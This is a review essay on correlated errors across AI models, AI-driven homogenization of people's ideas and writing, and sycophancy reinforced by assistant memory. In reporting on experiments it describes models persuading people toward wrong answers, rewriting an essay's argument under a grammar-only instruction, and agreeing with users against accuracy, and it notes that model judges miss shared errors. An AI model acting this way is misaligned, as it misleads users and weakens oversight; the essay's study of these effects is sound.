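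Simple agreement makes accurate models look alike, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that would occur by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

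Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind assistants use. Their measure of similarity adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and their answers are unrelated, they will both be right on 49% of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 3%, for a total of 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, which is halfway between 52% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that a model gives to each option.

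In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate. Nine models from seven companies judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of judges, nine such models are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. On two other sets of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5 independent ones.

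The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On the other two sets, the best single model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Using models from different companies made little difference. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors to 0.46.

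This test counts an answer as a mistake when it differs from what most of the 100 annotators said. On items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the errors came from calling a pair contradictory when most annotators did not. The models may share a lower threshold for contradiction than the annotators had, which is a real similarity but not quite the same as nine advisers getting a fact wrong.

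Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judge models gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. An employee who asks a second assistant to check a forecast from the first may therefore be reassured by a check that misses errors the two assistants share.

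### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

Some questions are harder than others, and this alone makes models' errors correlated. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Every model has a 95% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 45% chance of answering a hard one correctly, independently of the other models. Each model is then right 70% of the time. If two models' errors were uncorrelated, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 15%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.30, although neither has influenced the other and they share only which questions they find hard.

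Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection in detail. Two of them helped to raise the alarm in the first place. Nikhil Garg is a co-author of Kim and colleagues' paper, and Manish Raghavan wrote the paper on two firms with one hiring algorithm. They went back to the two leaderboards and calculated how much agreement to expect if each question had its own difficulty, using a standard model from educational testing:

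probability of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the AI model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. With d held constant, the models' errors looked strongly correlated, as in the earlier work. When d could vary, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and it became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

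This doesn't settle the matter, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty was how many models had failed it. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will simply look hard. Jo and colleagues show this with a second experiment. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their design and training data, the errors looked unrelated, but the correlation among those models reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't show whether the models are a monoculture or merely face the same hard questions.

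One solution is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli sorted the sentence pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed about them. On the main set, this explained only 7% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent voters, or 14% with a finer sorting. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. Because the draws were independent, this correlation could come only from the items themselves. It is much lower than the 0.33 to 0.39 among models.

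For an organization, I think the objection matters less than it does for a theorist, and more for the remedy than for the diagnosis.

Shared errors do the same damage to an average or a vote, whatever their cause. But if approval times are hard for everyone to predict, the colleagues would have made the same mistake even without an assistant. If a rule changed after the models' training ended, the question is hard for every model, but a lawyer who has read the new rule can answer it easily, so the company can avoid the error by asking her.

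### Three models and a crowd of forecasters

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro, examines whether AI models make the same mistakes and whether users repeat them, using questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. In the first of three studies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions. An error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a typical figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

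The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both errors are calculated by subtracting the same outcome from a forecast, which makes them move together. This would happen even with two forecasters who had entirely separate sources of information. Say half the events happen, each forecaster always says either 70% or 30%, and events they rate at 70% happen 70% of the time. Both errors are negative when an event happens and positive when it doesn't, so their correlation is 0.84. If the forecasters said 77% or 23% instead, which would make them about as accurate as the three models, the correlation would be 0.71.

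Such a correlation also doesn't make the second forecaster redundant. If both forecasters say 70%, a manager who knows that their information is separate should put the chance at about 84%. The 0.77 is the right figure for what a team loses by simply averaging, because the averaging formula includes each forecast's full distance from the truth. But the human figure comes from an earlier paper that used different data. A fair comparison would calculate the correlation between human errors on the same 568 questions in the same way, and would probably give a much higher figure than 0.1 to 0.3.

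The second study asks whether people had begun to follow the models. It covers 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and compares the crowd's last forecast before that November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But it had also moved towards what eventually happened, which the models' forecasts partly reflect. Spiro separates the two with a regression:

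change in crowd forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (model forecast − old forecast)

The coefficient β₂ works roughly like a reliance weight for the whole crowd. The estimate was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073, so the test detected no shift towards the models beyond the shift towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also measured the influence of models released in 2024 or later, which nobody could have consulted in February 2023. And the crowd's forecast is a median, which hardly moves if a minority copies an AI.

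In the third study, Spiro compares the subjects on which people and models were too ready to expect a yes. Across five subject areas, the crowd's bias closely matched the models' before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28). Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. If so, an assistant would tend to confirm its users' mistakes instead of correcting them, and the table above would be too optimistic in assuming that its errors are unrelated to theirs. But each correlation uses only five data points, and the change between them was not statistically significant. The shared outcomes could also make the biases look more alike than they are, because both people and models will seem too ready to expect a yes in any subject where few of the events happened.

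The models were also much worse forecasters than the crowd, with an average squared error of 0.16 to 0.18 against 0.08, so forecasters had good reason to ignore them. That reason has since largely disappeared. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points a year earlier. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a different set of questions. The larger team of all 274 bots in Wilson's report did worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points. Forecasters now have more to gain from consulting a model than they did in 2023, so Spiro's null result is weak evidence of how much they rely on one today.

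### How often people adopt wrong advice

Counting how often people agree with an AI exaggerates their reliance, because some would have given the same answer anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*

(2025) describes two measures that avoid this. Its "switch fraction" is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Its "weight of advice" is what fraction of the way they move towards the AI's answer, and corresponds to the reliance weight w. If a lawyer first expects approval to take 12 months, the assistant's answer is 8 and she settles on 10, she has moved halfway, so w is 0.5.

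A shared assistant does the most harm when people trust it on questions it gets wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people do this. Students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The first four discussions gave the model a good or a bad record, and the researchers then measured how many students adopted its answer on the fifth question.

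About 90% of students switched to the model's answer on the fifth question when they had been unsure about it and hadn't learned the correct answers to the earlier questions. It made no difference whether the model had been right or wrong in all four earlier discussions, or whether its fifth answer was correct. When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, 95% followed a model that had been right every time, and 61% followed one that had been wrong every time.

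In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was now one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The model always argued for the wrong answer.

| Share of confident, correct students who switched to the wrong answer after a conversation | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
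| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row isn't statistically significant. Suppose ten colleagues all know the right answer, and each consults a shared assistant that is wrong. If each has a 48% chance of switching to its answer, about five will, and a third of the time a majority of the team will be wrong.

Conversation made the advice more persuasive. Across all conditions, 42% of students switched answers after a discussion and 17% after a one-line hint that only stated the answer. In the fourth experiment, students followed language models 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. Students still showed some discernment. In the first discussion, among those who disagreed with the model on questions they felt confident about, 84% switched when it argued for the correct answer and 57% when it argued for a false one.

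These figures probably overstate what happens in an office. The model had been explicitly allowed to make things up, while an ordinary assistant isn't set up to mislead anyone. The questions were also puzzles that the students got right only half the time. But an ordinary assistant also gives fluent reasons for its wrong answers, and much office work resembles the condition without feedback. The launch team won't find out for months whether the assistant was right about regulators, and even then a delay could have many causes.

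*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI was not meant to persuade and was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants rejected its advice 39% of the time when it was wrong and 28% of the time when it was right, so they could barely tell the difference. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI, but were right at most 64% of the time using their own judgment. Interfaces that gave more information changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

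The timing of advice may matter too. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people spot targets from a simulated drone while an AI marked each object as a target or not. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50% of the time if it answered instantly and 61% if it answered after a delay, while simulated teams of eight were right 74% and 100% of the time respectively. The paper's explanation is that the delay let people form their own view first, which made their errors less alike. Less similar errors can't fully explain the teams' 100%, because eight independent voters who are each right 61% of the time would reach only about 73% by majority. The simulation also weighted responses by speed, and the slower AI was also more accurate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

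### How an AI can make people's errors less alike

In all these cases users repeat the AI's mistakes, but an experiment in cancer diagnosis had the opposite result. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to four groups of 84. Each trainee classified 30 chest scans as showing a benign or a malignant growth. Some had help from a non-conversational, predictive AI that outlined the growth and estimated the probability that it was malignant. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

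Trainees were right 67.8% of the time without AI and 75.5% of the time with AI during the task. The researchers also calculated how every possible committee of three trainees from the same group would have voted. Committees would have been right 70.5% of the time without AI and 82.6% with it. The committees gained more than the individuals because the remaining errors overlapped less. Without AI, a trainee's typical mistake was one that 47 of the other 83 trainees had also made, compared with 26 with AI. Some of that fall reflects fewer errors overall, but the correlation between two trainees' errors also fell, from roughly 0.36 to 0.09.

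This can happen because most of the trainees were already misreading the same scans, many of which the AI read correctly. They also rejected the AI's advice more often when it was wrong (67% of the time) than when it was right (23%). The average trainee with AI therefore made about 7.4 errors, of which 5.7 came from rejecting correct advice and 1.7 from accepting wrong advice. Different trainees tended to reject correct advice on different scans, so a vote can cancel those errors. Most trainees disagreed with the AI on the five scans it got wrong, so a majority could usually correct it.

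For yes-or-no questions there is a formula for how much correlation an assistant adds among people who would otherwise err independently:

ρ = c(1 − c)(e₁ − e₀)² / (e(1 − e))

Here c is how often the assistant is right, e₀ is a user's error rate when it is right, e₁ is the error rate when it is wrong, and e is the user's overall error rate. The correlation the assistant adds between users' errors depends mainly on the gap between e₁ and e₀. If people err about equally often whether or not the assistant is right, it adds almost no correlation, however often they consult it.

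| Users | Error rate when the AI is right | Error rate when the AI is wrong | Correlation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who copy every answer | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| The voters in the earlier example who mostly follow an assistant | 10% | 70% | 0.34 |
| Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, if every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer | 28% | 61% | 0.09 |
| Trainees in He and colleagues with AI during the task | 23% | 33% | 0.01 |

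The AI alone would have been right on 83.3% of the scans, slightly more than the 82.6% for committees of trainees who used it. The trainees' independence made them less likely to share errors, but it also led them to miss many correct answers. Only trainees who had AI help both in a preparatory workshop and during the task formed committees that beat the AI, at 88.8%.

This result may not apply to chat assistants. The trainees could see the scan next to the AI's estimate and could use the estimated probability to judge when to doubt it, whereas the students in the persuasion experiments faced a confident argument. The trainees also had an incentive to be accurate, because the top performers won a cash prize. The AI made only five mistakes, so the finding that trainees could spot them depends on five scans. And the committees were hypothetical, so no trainee could talk another out of a correct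 diagnosis.

In a second study, with 240 other trainees, the benefit could last after the AI was taken away. Trainees who had AI help on only the first 15 scans were right on 87.7% of the remaining 15, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had it, and their committees were right 93.2% of the time instead of 82.1%. AI help given only in the workshop worked less well for groups. In the first study, it raised individual accuracy from 67.8% to 71.0%, but committees fell 6.4 percentage points short of what independent voters of the same accuracy would achieve, instead of 5.1. He et al. suggest that the annotated examples taught everyone to approach the scans in the same way, while trainees who used the AI on the task itself compared its assessment of each scan with their own.

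## Why ideas and writing become more alike

The trainees who read chest scans were looking for a right answer, but a slogan, a product idea or a plan for a new market can be good in many ways, and a company usually wants several to choose from. If ten employees hand in good but similar work, their manager still has little choice.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) report the experiment that much later research builds on. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

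Writers with access to five AI ideas produced stories that scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which roughly meant how publishable a story was. Most of the gain went to people who had done badly on a creativity test beforehand, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. But the stories in both AI groups also resembled one another more than the unaided stories did. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned only about 8 points, so these increases were about a tenth of the range.

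Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI but the writers together produce less varied work. The two firms that each bought the same hiring algorithm were in a similar position.

### Why people get similar suggestions

An assistant's model gives each possible answer a probability and picks one partly at random. Everyone who asks for a slogan draws from much the same set, so two colleagues will often get the same idea if the model gives it a high probability.

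Training can make a model's most likely ideas even more likely. A model first learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Developers then tune it on examples of good answers, and then on people's ratings of competing answers. Raters tend to favor conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to research summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias.

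In the standard version of this last step, the probability of an answer after tuning is proportional to

p × exp(r/β)

Here p is the answer's probability before tuning, r is its score based on raters' preferences, and β controls how far tuning can move the model from its original state. Suppose several answers are equally good, but raters favor typical ones and so add α log p to each answer's score. After tuning, the probabilities of these answers are proportional to p raised to the power 1 + α/β.

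Suppose a model starts with three equally good ideas, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Raising each probability to the power of 2 and rescaling them to total 100% changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. The chance that two users get the same idea rises from 46% to 65%. The third idea becomes much rarer, even though it is as good as the others.

Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which variety fell after tuning on preference ratings but not after tuning on examples. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers were already very similar after tuning on examples, before any tuning on ratings. They argue that the ideas models repeat most come from the original training text and that tuning only brings them out.

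To test this, they added metaphors to the examples used for tuning a small model. After one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and didn't adopt the sandwich comparison. It adopted implausible comparisons like this only after five to seven copies of the example. But a single example of the comparison that the model already made most often raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. If larger models behave the same way, developers will struggle to restore variety just by adding unusual examples.

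Narrowing isn't inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also describes models whose answers were more varied than the material they were meant to match.

Users then narrow the range further, because their own ideas tend to stay near a suggestion once they have read it. Psychologists call this fixation. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by writers with access to AI ideas were about 5% more similar to an AI idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. An example on a whiteboard can have the same effect, but only on the people in the room.

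### What similarity scores can show

Researchers usually compare texts by turning each one into an embedding. This is a list of several hundred numbers or more from another AI model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two lists, *a* and *b*, is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the lists' lengths. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score near 0.

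In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, using requests taken from real conversations with chatbots. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Intermediate scores like these are hard to interpret, but some answers shared exact wording. Asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

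Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they now describe that comparison as only a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison with pairs of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both share a subject, length and tone. Such pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of the pairs Jiang and colleagues were evaluating. So the models do repeat ideas, but much less than a score of 0.8 suggests.

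Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, that models asked for a metaphor about time nearly all compare it to a river or a weaver. In their sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 81% mentioned a river, 18% a sculptor, 16% a pickpocket and 14% a weaver, and many other comparisons appeared less often. They take this as evidence that the models have alternatives that a better prompt could bring out. But for a company that wants ten fresh metaphors, eight about rivers are no better than a mix of rivers and weavers.

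Neither paper measured how varied people's answers are. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may simply reflect a human habit.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. For the main comparison, they kept one model from each of seven companies so that closely related models wouldn't distort the result. The models were individually about as original as the people, but their answers were much more alike than the people's answers were.

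| Test | Average distance between two models' answers | Average distance between two people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| List unusual uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Write a chain of associations from a starting word | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Models could look alike just because they phrase things alike, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the first test using only one-word answers. The distances became 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people. That halves the gap, which suggests that phrasing explains part of the gap but not all.

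Five versions of Meta's Llama model differed from one another about as much as models from seven different companies did. If this still holds for newer models, a company that buys assistants from several vendors gains little variety in ideas. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that models converge because their developers use overlapping collections of web text and similar training methods. Models can also repeat very specific choices. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists when asked for unrelated words.

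### How much a group's work narrows

People can ignore, combine or rewrite what a model suggests, so similar suggestions don't necessarily lead to equally similar work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) gives the best overall estimate, pooling 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. People using AI produced more similar work. The pooled effect was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334), according to the conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026).

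This is a small effect by the usual convention. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece of AI-assisted work will be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen piece of unaided work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that de Rooij and Biskjaer found no clear differences between the other tasks, which were writing, visual art and very open exercises like listing uses for a paper clip. Most brainstorming at work is about a defined problem, so the pooled figure may understate the effect there.

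They also found a small loss of variety outside the laboratory, in essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. A few studies suggest that people's ideas remain more alike when they later work without AI. Both findings rest on little data, and the first compares two periods that differ in other ways too.

The narrowing can be severe. In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School reanalyzed earlier experiments, including one in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all the ideas from people without it, according to Penn Today. Nine people separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The toy task was more striking than typical, but variety fell significantly in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments, according to the Mack Institute's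 *New in Nature*. The participants used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 gave more varied ideas, though still far less varied than people's, according to Axios' *Study* (2025).

A small average effect can accompany a fall from 100% to 6% partly because an idea stops being unique as soon as one other person has it, so the measure depends heavily on group size. Suppose each person picks at random from 15 equally likely ideas. About 7% of the ideas would be unique in a group of 40, compared with 54% in a team of ten. A company that collects suggestions from hundreds of employees will therefore notice the repetition much sooner than a small team.

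### When AI changes what people argue

Similar conclusions in two memos can hide a disagreement, while similar phrasing does little harm. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. The other 27 had it generate much of their text, and their share of neutral essays was 69% higher than that of the group without access.

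The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied as everyone else. People who care little about a question may be more likely both to have AI write for them and to have no strong view, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference. Another limitation is that an AI model classified the essays' positions. Still, the result is worrying for a manager who asks ten people to write down whether a product should launch. If several of them think it shouldn't but send her balanced memos, she won't learn that they object.

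Abdulhai and colleagues ran a second test that doesn't depend on who chooses to use AI. They asked three AI models to revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, using comments from a human expert. The models made larger changes than the students had made in their own revisions, and changed the essays in roughly the same direction, whereas the students' changes had gone in many directions. The models also tended to make the essays more favorable to self-driving cars.

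This happened even when the models had instructions to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, a model reversed this reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense.

AI can also make people judge work by more similar standards. Abdulhai and colleagues compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, one that a detection tool classed as human and one that it classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews' scores were one point higher on average, and the reviews focused less on how clear and significant the research was. If a company's managers use the same assistant to assess proposals, they may reject an unusual idea even if it wasn't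 lost during writing.

### How much users can undo

Most of these experiments gave people little reason to be original. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether rewarding originality would make a difference. In one study 200 people wrote a short story, and in another 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half the people in each study could use GPT-5 mini as they liked. Half of those with AI and half of those without could win a bonus for originality, and the rest could earn one for technical quality.

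Most people who had AI asked it for a complete draft, and these first drafts were very similar. Many stories began with "I woke up". People then edited the drafts, and the final texts were more varied. On the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts were. The final texts were still more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. In the story study, everybody had planned their story for up to five minutes without AI, so AI made the writing more alike even when people had started with their own ideas.

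In the pitch study, people who used AI wrote more varied texts when they could win the originality bonus, on six of seven embedding measures. The difference was in the same direction in the story study, but with half as many people it wasn't statistically significant. The bonus didn't restore all the variety of unaided writing in either study, and it lowered technical quality a little.

Jo and Raghavan also measured what share of each final text came word for word from the AI. In the pitch study, the median was 87% for people rewarded for quality and 67% for people rewarded for originality. Stories that kept little AI text were generally as varied as stories written without AI, even though their writers had asked it for help about three times on average. Writing longer prompts seemed to make little difference, so most of the recovered variety probably came from people's own editing. People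 with more AI experience kept more of its text, which suggests that practice alone won't solve the problem.

The effect also depends on which part of the work the AI does. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked without AI, some got both a metaphor and an explanation from an AI, and some wrote their own metaphor and used AI only to help with the explanation. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group.

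| Writers | No AI | AI suggested the metaphor | AI helped explain the writer's own metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers', perhaps because they drew on comparisons from other languages. When the AI suggested metaphors, those in both groups became more alike, and the difference between the groups was no longer detectable. When it helped only with explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before, but the explanations drifted towards a common style.

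Readers gave higher ratings to work by people who got their ideas from the AI, so this study showed the same conflict between individual and group as Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The AI also could not replace a varied group. Dong and Yakura told models to play each participant, using details such as age, education and first language, but even the best model's metaphors had only about 75% of the variety of those by unaided writers.

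The writers in Dong and Yakura's study had chosen their metaphor before the AI helped them, whereas the models that edited essays could rewrite the claims. This difference may explain why Dong and Yakura's result seems to conflict with the finding that even grammar edits change an essay's argument. An employee who wants help with wording may therefore be safer asking for suggestions than letting the AI edit the text.

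### Lost variety or pooled expertise

Work can also become more alike because people learn what their colleagues already knew. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They spent a day on real product problems from their own units, and researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed more balanced solutions.

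In the working-paper version, which covers 776 people, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) found that people working alone with AI did 0.37 standard deviations better than people working alone without it, and as well as pairs without AI. An embedding measure might well count the convergence between departments as homogenization, even though the individual proposals got better.

A simple example shows when such convergence helps. Suppose an engineer and a marketer each know six things that matter for a new product, with no overlap. An assistant knows five of the engineer's six and five of the marketer's. Without AI, each writes a proposal that covers six points. If both rely completely on the assistant, each proposal covers the same ten. A company that picks one of the two proposals is better off with AI. But if it combines them, it gets ten points instead of the twelve it would have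 had without AI, and the missing two are the ones only a specialist knew.

Evidence from medical research suggests that assistants can pool expertise in this way. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, models and three experts answered questions about studies of microbes and cancer. A model's answer overlapped with an expert's about as much as two experts' answers overlapped with each other. But the models tended to include points from all three experts. Their answers were also much more similar to one another than the experts' were. Using one assistant therefore adds a lot of breadth, but using a second adds little more.

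Repetition does more harm when a company wants one excellent idea. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten independent ideas will score about 65 on average. Now suppose AI raises the average to 54, but ten people come up with only three different ideas between them. The best will score about 62 or 63, which is lower than before even though the typical idea has improved. To match the original 65, AI would have to raise the average by about 7 points instead of 4. If each salesperson writes a pitch for a different customer, however, similar pitches do no harm and the company gets the full 4-point improvement.

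Procter & Gamble's result is therefore good news for a company that needs each proposal to make both technical and commercial sense. But a company looking for its next big product benefits more from variety among the proposals, and ten well-balanced proposals could all describe the same product.

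## How an assistant that adapts to its user can reinforce that user's beliefs

A shared model makes colleagues' work more alike, but each colleague's assistant may also keep a record of that person's opinions. If each assistant tends to agree with its user's opinions, colleagues' views could grow further apart. Researchers call an assistant's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*.

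### How the loop would work

Suppose the engineer at the medical device company tells her assistant in March that the product will be ready to launch on 1 June. The assistant replies that regulators may need longer. Its memory system then stores one line: "User believes a 1 June launch is realistic." In April she asks for help writing an update to the sales team. The assistant writes a draft that assumes the June date, and she becomes a little surer of it. In her next message she calls June "certain", and the system replaces the old note with a stronger one.

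Each step is plausible, but researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Step | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| The user states a view | Whether people look for examples that fit their own guess |
| The system stores a summary | Whether the assistant's corrections survive, in simulated chats |
| Later answers depend on the summary | How often models change their answers to match it |
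| The user grows more confident | How people's confidence and choices change after a few minutes of chat |
| The next summary is stronger | Only whether people reveal more about themselves over five days |

The user doesn't have to be gullible for the loop to work. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with a model of a perfectly rational user. When this user sees a new example, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is

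new odds = old odds × (chance of the example if the view is right) / (chance of the example if the view is wrong)

Learning from examples leads a user towards the truth if the examples come from the real world. A sycophantic assistant instead picks examples that would be typical if her stated view were right. The user doesn't know this, so she counts each example as new evidence.

Suppose ten colleagues all think there is a 60% chance of launching in June. When their assistants ask for a best guess, six say yes and four say no. Each assistant then offers ten examples from other companies, seven that fit its user's guess and three that don't. Suppose also that an example fitting the guess is 70% likely if the guess is right and 30% likely if it is wrong. The six who said yes end up 98% sure that the product will launch in June, and the four who said no end up 95% sure that it won't. The group's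 average belief is still about 60%, so it has learned nothing, but its members now strongly disagree. If the examples had been a fair sample of real launches, enough of them would have led all ten colleagues to the right answer.

### Whether stored memories make models agree more

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the middle of the loop with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked the study's chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave each student's history to five models, along with ten requests for personal advice from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the original writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

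| Model | Sycophantic replies without any history | Change with the full chat history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

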